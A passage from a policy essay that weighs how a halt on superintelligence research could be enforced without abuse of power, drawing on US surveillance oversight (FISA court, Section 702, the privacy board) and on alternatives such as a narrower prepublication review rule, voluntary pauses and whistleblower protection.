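The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer. A person who controlled an obedient superintelligence could silence critics without a licensing board. But Scher and colleagues mostly fear that nobody could control such a system, so this part of their reply applies only if developers solve that problem. The reply also assumes that governments obey the halt. A government that enforced the halt on everyone else while secretly continuing its own research could end up with the same concentration of power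 and even fewer competitors. A halt would also leave governments with today's AI models, which can already read messages cheaply enough to monitor whole professions.

On balance, the reply gives a good reason to fear unrestricted development, at least for anyone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. It gives little reason to trust officials with the powers a halt would create. A person could reasonably believe both that a halt is worth the risk and that some government would abuse those powers.

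### If the student were a critic

Suppose the student in the test case also writes a popular blog that accuses the government of lying about the halt. Officials could refuse to renew the student's licence, classify the training method, delay the next paper or investigate the student's messages. They could plausibly justify each step, because the student has found something the law is meant to suppress.

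A judge would ask whether the government would have done the same to someone who kept quiet. Anthropic could at least cite Hegseth's public statements and Michael's memo. The student might have only a short letter citing national security, and would need the records of other researchers' cases to show unequal treatment. If those records were secret, a student whom officials had targeted for the blog would look the same as one they had treated fairly.

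## Which safeguards and milder measures reduce the cost?

A student whom officials had targeted over a blog would be better protected if someone outside the government department could check its decisions. American surveillance law is a good test of such checks because Congress has tried several there at once: judges, an outside board, expiry dates and published statistics.

### Judges

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Before wiretapping someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must normally show one of the court's judges probable cause to believe that the target is working for a foreign power. The judges usually hear only the government's side.

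The court rejected just 21 applications in roughly its first 40 years, then denied 26 in full and 50 in part in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2018). Part of that jump probably comes from a change in counting, because newer figures include draft applications that the government alters or withdraws after hearing the judges' concerns. In a letter to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) gave figures for 2025 counted both ways. Of 257 proposed applications, judges approved 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. They changed or refused 39%, but refused only about 1% outright. Among the 254 final applications, the letter lists only eight modifications. The judges clearly don't approve everything the government proposes, but the totals don't show whether their changes mattered much to the people under surveillance.

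Judges have had less control over surveillance under Section 702, a 2008 law that let agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies. The court approved general procedures once a year, not individual targets. The collection includes Americans' messages with those foreigners, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name without a warrant if they have specific grounds to expect the search to find foreign intelligence.

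Many searches had no such grounds. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, describes more than 70,000 improper searches in March 2017 connected with security checks on people who needed access to FBI buildings. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices violated the law and the Fourth Amendment. The abuses continued and peaked in late 2020 and early 2021. The Justice Department eventually identified more than 278,000 improper searches, and one analyst had looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

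The FBI's handling of searches for Americans improved after several rounds of reform. Staff must now write down their reasons and get approval before each search, and the Justice Department audits every one. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), these searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and 98.5% followed the rules in the months after a 2024 reform law. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) credits oversight with exposing the misuse, but does not predict that the improvement will last. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its head resigned in April 2025 after learning that the FBI planned to abolish the post.

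FBI searches of Americans' data have also started to rise again, by about 35% in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Political misuse would show up in this category, though the increase may have an innocent explanation.

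The FBI's record suggests that, in enforcing a halt on AI research, a judge's approval of general procedures would offer little protection unless someone also audited individual searches. Even with audits, the FBI's worst misuse came after the court's 2018 ruling, and most of the Americans affected never knew about it.

### Boards and appeals

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of September 2001 to check that counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its five seats are shared between the two parties. In January 2025 the White House asked two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign, and President Trump fired them when they did not. Another member was leaving as planned, so the board was down to one member, a Republican, and could not open or close projects, according to The Record.

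In May, a judge ordered the two fired members of the privacy board reinstated (JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025)). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that order on 1 July, then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)). The Supreme Court sided with the president in 2026. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, expects the ruling to apply to other commissions that can sue, make binding rules or decide claims. The privacy board mostly investigates and advises, so its members may still have a case. The appeal was apparently undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should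 Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board.

The board's staff could still publish their 2026 report on Section 702 because a full board had approved the project in December 2024. But no quorum voted on the report, which concludes that the country is safer with the programme. A board overseeing a halt would need members whom the president could not remove, but after the Supreme Court's ruling, Congress may be unable to guarantee that protection for any board with real power. Letting courts or the states appoint some members might help, although it would raise its own constitutional questions.

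Appeals against classification have a better record, at least for people who can wait. Anyone may ask an agency to declassify a particular document and, after a refusal or a long silence, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a group of senior officials from several agencies. The panel decides by majority vote, so the agency that wants secrecy cannot block a release alone. By the end of the 2015 fiscal year, it had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about three-quarters, including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). People presumably appeal when they expect to win, so the rate would not necessarily be as high for all classified documents.

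The panel later became very slow. In the 2019 fiscal year it decided 24 appeals and had 1,286 waiting (ISCAP 2019), a backlog that would take more than 50 years to clear at that rate. The panel also released less, upholding full secrecy for 41 of the 88 documents it considered. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers brings most of the appeals. The student could not wait years for a file needed in a thesis chapter, though historians sometimes can.

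### Expiry dates and public reporting

An expiry date forces lawmakers to vote again if they want to keep a power. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, after longer renewals failed, it passed two short extensions, the second by 261 votes to 111 in the House (Michigan Public, 2026). The law lapsed on 12 June. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that support among Democrats had collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who had worked on mortgages, to run the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

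The collection did not stop, because existing court orders stay in force until they expire. The latest permit collection until 17 March 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day (Michigan Public). Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that in November, supporters of the law hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill.

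Expiry dates have done more to improve surveillance powers than to end them. Congress made the 2024 reforms as part of a renewal, when supporters needed critics' votes. However, the business-records section that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records did lapse in March 2020, and a narrower 1998 version replaced it. The government made only three applications under that version in 2025.

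If a halt had an expiry date, companies might keep their teams and chips ready for the day it ended, and other countries might doubt that the United States would stay in. One solution is to make the limits on large training runs permanent but have the powers over individuals expire every three years or so.

Public statistics help lawmakers judge whether a power should be renewed. A 2015 law requires the courts to publish the surveillance court's figures (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*), and the intelligence agencies have released their own every year since 2014. Without these figures, few outsiders would know about the rise in sensitive searches. Some of the numbers are nearly useless, though, such as the government's statement that it wiretapped "between zero and 499" Americans under court orders in 2025.

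The public also tends to learn the most useful facts late. In March 2026 the surveillance court told agencies to rebuild the tools they use to filter intercepted messages, but the ruling was still secret when The American Prospect (2026) described it in May. The Cato Institute (2026), which had asked for FBI records of misuse, learned that it would get its first 128 pages on 15 August, two months after the law's expiry date. A halt law could require secret rulings to be published automatically after, say, 90 days, with only the technical method removed.

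### A narrower review rule

A government could apply these lessons to prepublication review, the power that would affect the most ordinary scientists. In plain words, a narrower rule might say:

1. You must submit a paper only if it describes something on a published list, such as a method that at least halves the computation needed to train a general-purpose model on a stated test. Only the legislature may add to the list.
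2. The reviewers have 30 days. If you hear nothing, you may publish.
3. If they refuse, they must tell you in writing which passages are the problem, which item on the list applies and what harm they expect.
4. You may appeal to a judge, who must rule within 30 days. The government has to prove its case.
5. If you lose, the government pays you a fixed sum, whether or not anyone would have bought your method.
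6. The reviewers may not know your name, and nobody may use your opinions or friendships against you.

The deadline and the burden of proof would also partly meet the *Freedman* conditions. Each term corrects a past failure but also makes the ban easier to get around.

| Term | Failure it addresses | What enforcement loses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Vague words such as "dramatically" | New kinds of method stay legal until lawmakers act |
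| Deadline | Bolton's approval letter, which never came | Overworked reviewers let some dangerous papers through |
| Written reasons | Pauling's one-line passport refusal | Authors learn exactly which idea is valuable |
| Appeal | Fouchier's challenge, which no higher court decided | Some judges will release methods by mistake |
| Compensation | Inventors who had to prove a market for a secret | The public pays, and some people may seek the money |
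| No use of opinions | The charge about Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb | Reviewers cannot single out someone who has promised to leak |

Limiting review to a closed list would make the work manageable. If the list covered 1% of 20,000 papers a year, reviewers could test each of those 200 papers for two weeks on eight chips. That would take about 62 chips running all year, compared with about 6,000 for testing every paper. Paying $50,000 for each refused paper would cost at most $10 million a year. A payment of that size would probably make up for the damage to a doctorate without encouraging many people to hunt for forbidden methods.

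The numerical threshold is probably the weakest part. An author could split a 50% saving into four papers that each save 16% (0.84^4 is about 0.5), and none of them would need review. The legislature could count related papers together, but then authors would have to know what everyone else had published. Someone could also use AI to flood the office with thousands of plausible papers just before the deadline. A refundable deposit might discourage this.

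Under this rule, the student would have to submit the paper and would probably get a refusal. But the student would know why within a month, could go to a judge, and would have some money to start another project.

### Funding conditions and voluntary pauses

Conditions on funding are milder than a ban because a scientist can decline the money and carry on. The biology rules rely heavily on such conditions, which tend to move research elsewhere. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Private laboratories continued, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. AI companies pay for most frontier research themselves, so funding conditions would slow universities far more than those companies.

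Scientists have sometimes paused research without being ordered to. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread drug resistance or cancer. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

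As far as anyone knows, Western researchers respected the pause. It lasted only about seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, which the scientists who proposed it expected to resume. Bird flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also stopped voluntarily in January 2012, promising a 60-day pause that lasted about a year. Nobody has shown that such a pause can last for decades. Thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI, but no leading company agreed to it.

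### Companies' limits on publication

AI companies already withhold much of their research. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Two graduate students released a similar model in August, before OpenAI published its own in November. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI kept the model's size and training method secret, citing both competition and safety.

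Scher expects that if leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, others would have to rely on open research, which is perhaps several months behind. That could delay a hidden project at the start, but would not keep it from making progress. Scher also points out that these secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, so they are hard to protect.

These limits put hardly any pressure on the public, and employees agree to them when they take the job. But they would slow a company's rivals more than the company itself.

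### Paying experts to do something else

After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists had little or no pay, and Western governments worried that Iran or North Korea might hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to work on civilian projects such as vaccines and nuclear safety, and tens of thousands of people took part.

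In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing. This is encouraging, but scientists who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with, and the survey measured stated willingness rather than whether anyone took such a job. Many scientists on the funded projects worked on them only part-time and kept their posts at weapons institutes. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

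A few hundred dollars a month made a real difference to a Russian physicist in 1994, but AI engineers would cost much more. Paying 5,000 of them $500,000 each would take $2.5 billion a year, still far less than the $18 billion that the American classification system cost in 2017. Smaller sums might be enough, because the engineers' legal alternatives would pay less during a halt. They could work on medical AI or on making existing models safer, although either job might keep them practiced in the skills that forbidden research requires.

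### Protected whistleblowing

Whistleblowing intrudes on fewer people than almost any other way of finding violations, because officials hear about a project from someone who already works on it. Scher rates it highly for finding secret projects and sees little risk that officials could use it for repression. He suggests anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families.

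His model for rewards is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Because informants earn nothing unless a case succeeds, they have little to gain from false reports. A secret foreign laboratory is unlikely to pay a fine, so a government would have to find other money to reward people who report it.

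Scher also suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that the company is doing no forbidden research. A well-organised violator could get false signatures, but each person who has to lie is another possible informant. In 2025 California passed a law that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. The law would not help someone who reports a project run by their own government.

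Insiders can also stay silent for a long time. While Western biologists were observing the 1974 pause, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. A secret AI project might need only a few dozen people, and far fewer if AI systems did most of the research.

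### Determined violators

The objection that voluntary measures restrain only people who were willing to stop anyway seems to apply to binding rules too. Soviet officials ran their programme in breach of a binding treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they had signed in 1972, and a prepublication rule would not have stopped them either. When a state means to cheat, it is more useful to compare measures by how well they uncover the project, and whistleblowing does that at least as well as most of the compulsory measures.

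The objection is much stronger for companies. A company that gives up research alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues, so managers who want to stop have a reason not to. A law that applies to every company removes that reason. The law could restrict companies and their large computers, while funding conditions, voluntary pauses and the narrower review rule cover universities. Some students would still do the research, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one of them could do with a few chips.

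### Emergencies

Safeguards may also disappear when people are frightened. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly let the NSA intercept some of Americans' international communications without going to the surveillance court. The New York Times revealed this in December 2005. Congress did not punish anyone, and in 2008 it passed Section 702, which made much of the programme legal.

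Security fears do not always keep surveillance powers in force. In 2026 President Trump cited military operations in Iran as a reason to extend Section 702 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026)), but Congress let it lapse. However, according to the Congressional Research Service, two senior senators had urged the administration on 6 June, six days before the lapse, to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap.

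Laws usually allow for emergencies by letting officials act before a court approves, but this doesn't guarantee that officials will go to the court. American surveillance law lets them start an urgent wiretap at once if they apply to the court within seven days. A review rule could similarly let officials hold a paper for a week before giving reasons, after which the author could publish unless a judge extended the ban. The surveillance law already had an emergency provision in 2001, but the Bush administration still bypassed the court.

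Limiting what the government collects is probably more reliable. Inspectors who check code and AI systems at large companies do not need an archive of researchers' private messages. If one existed, officials in a crisis could ignore a judge or dismiss a board and search it the same day. Without an archive, they would have to order companies to start collecting messages, and someone at a company might object or tell a newspaper.
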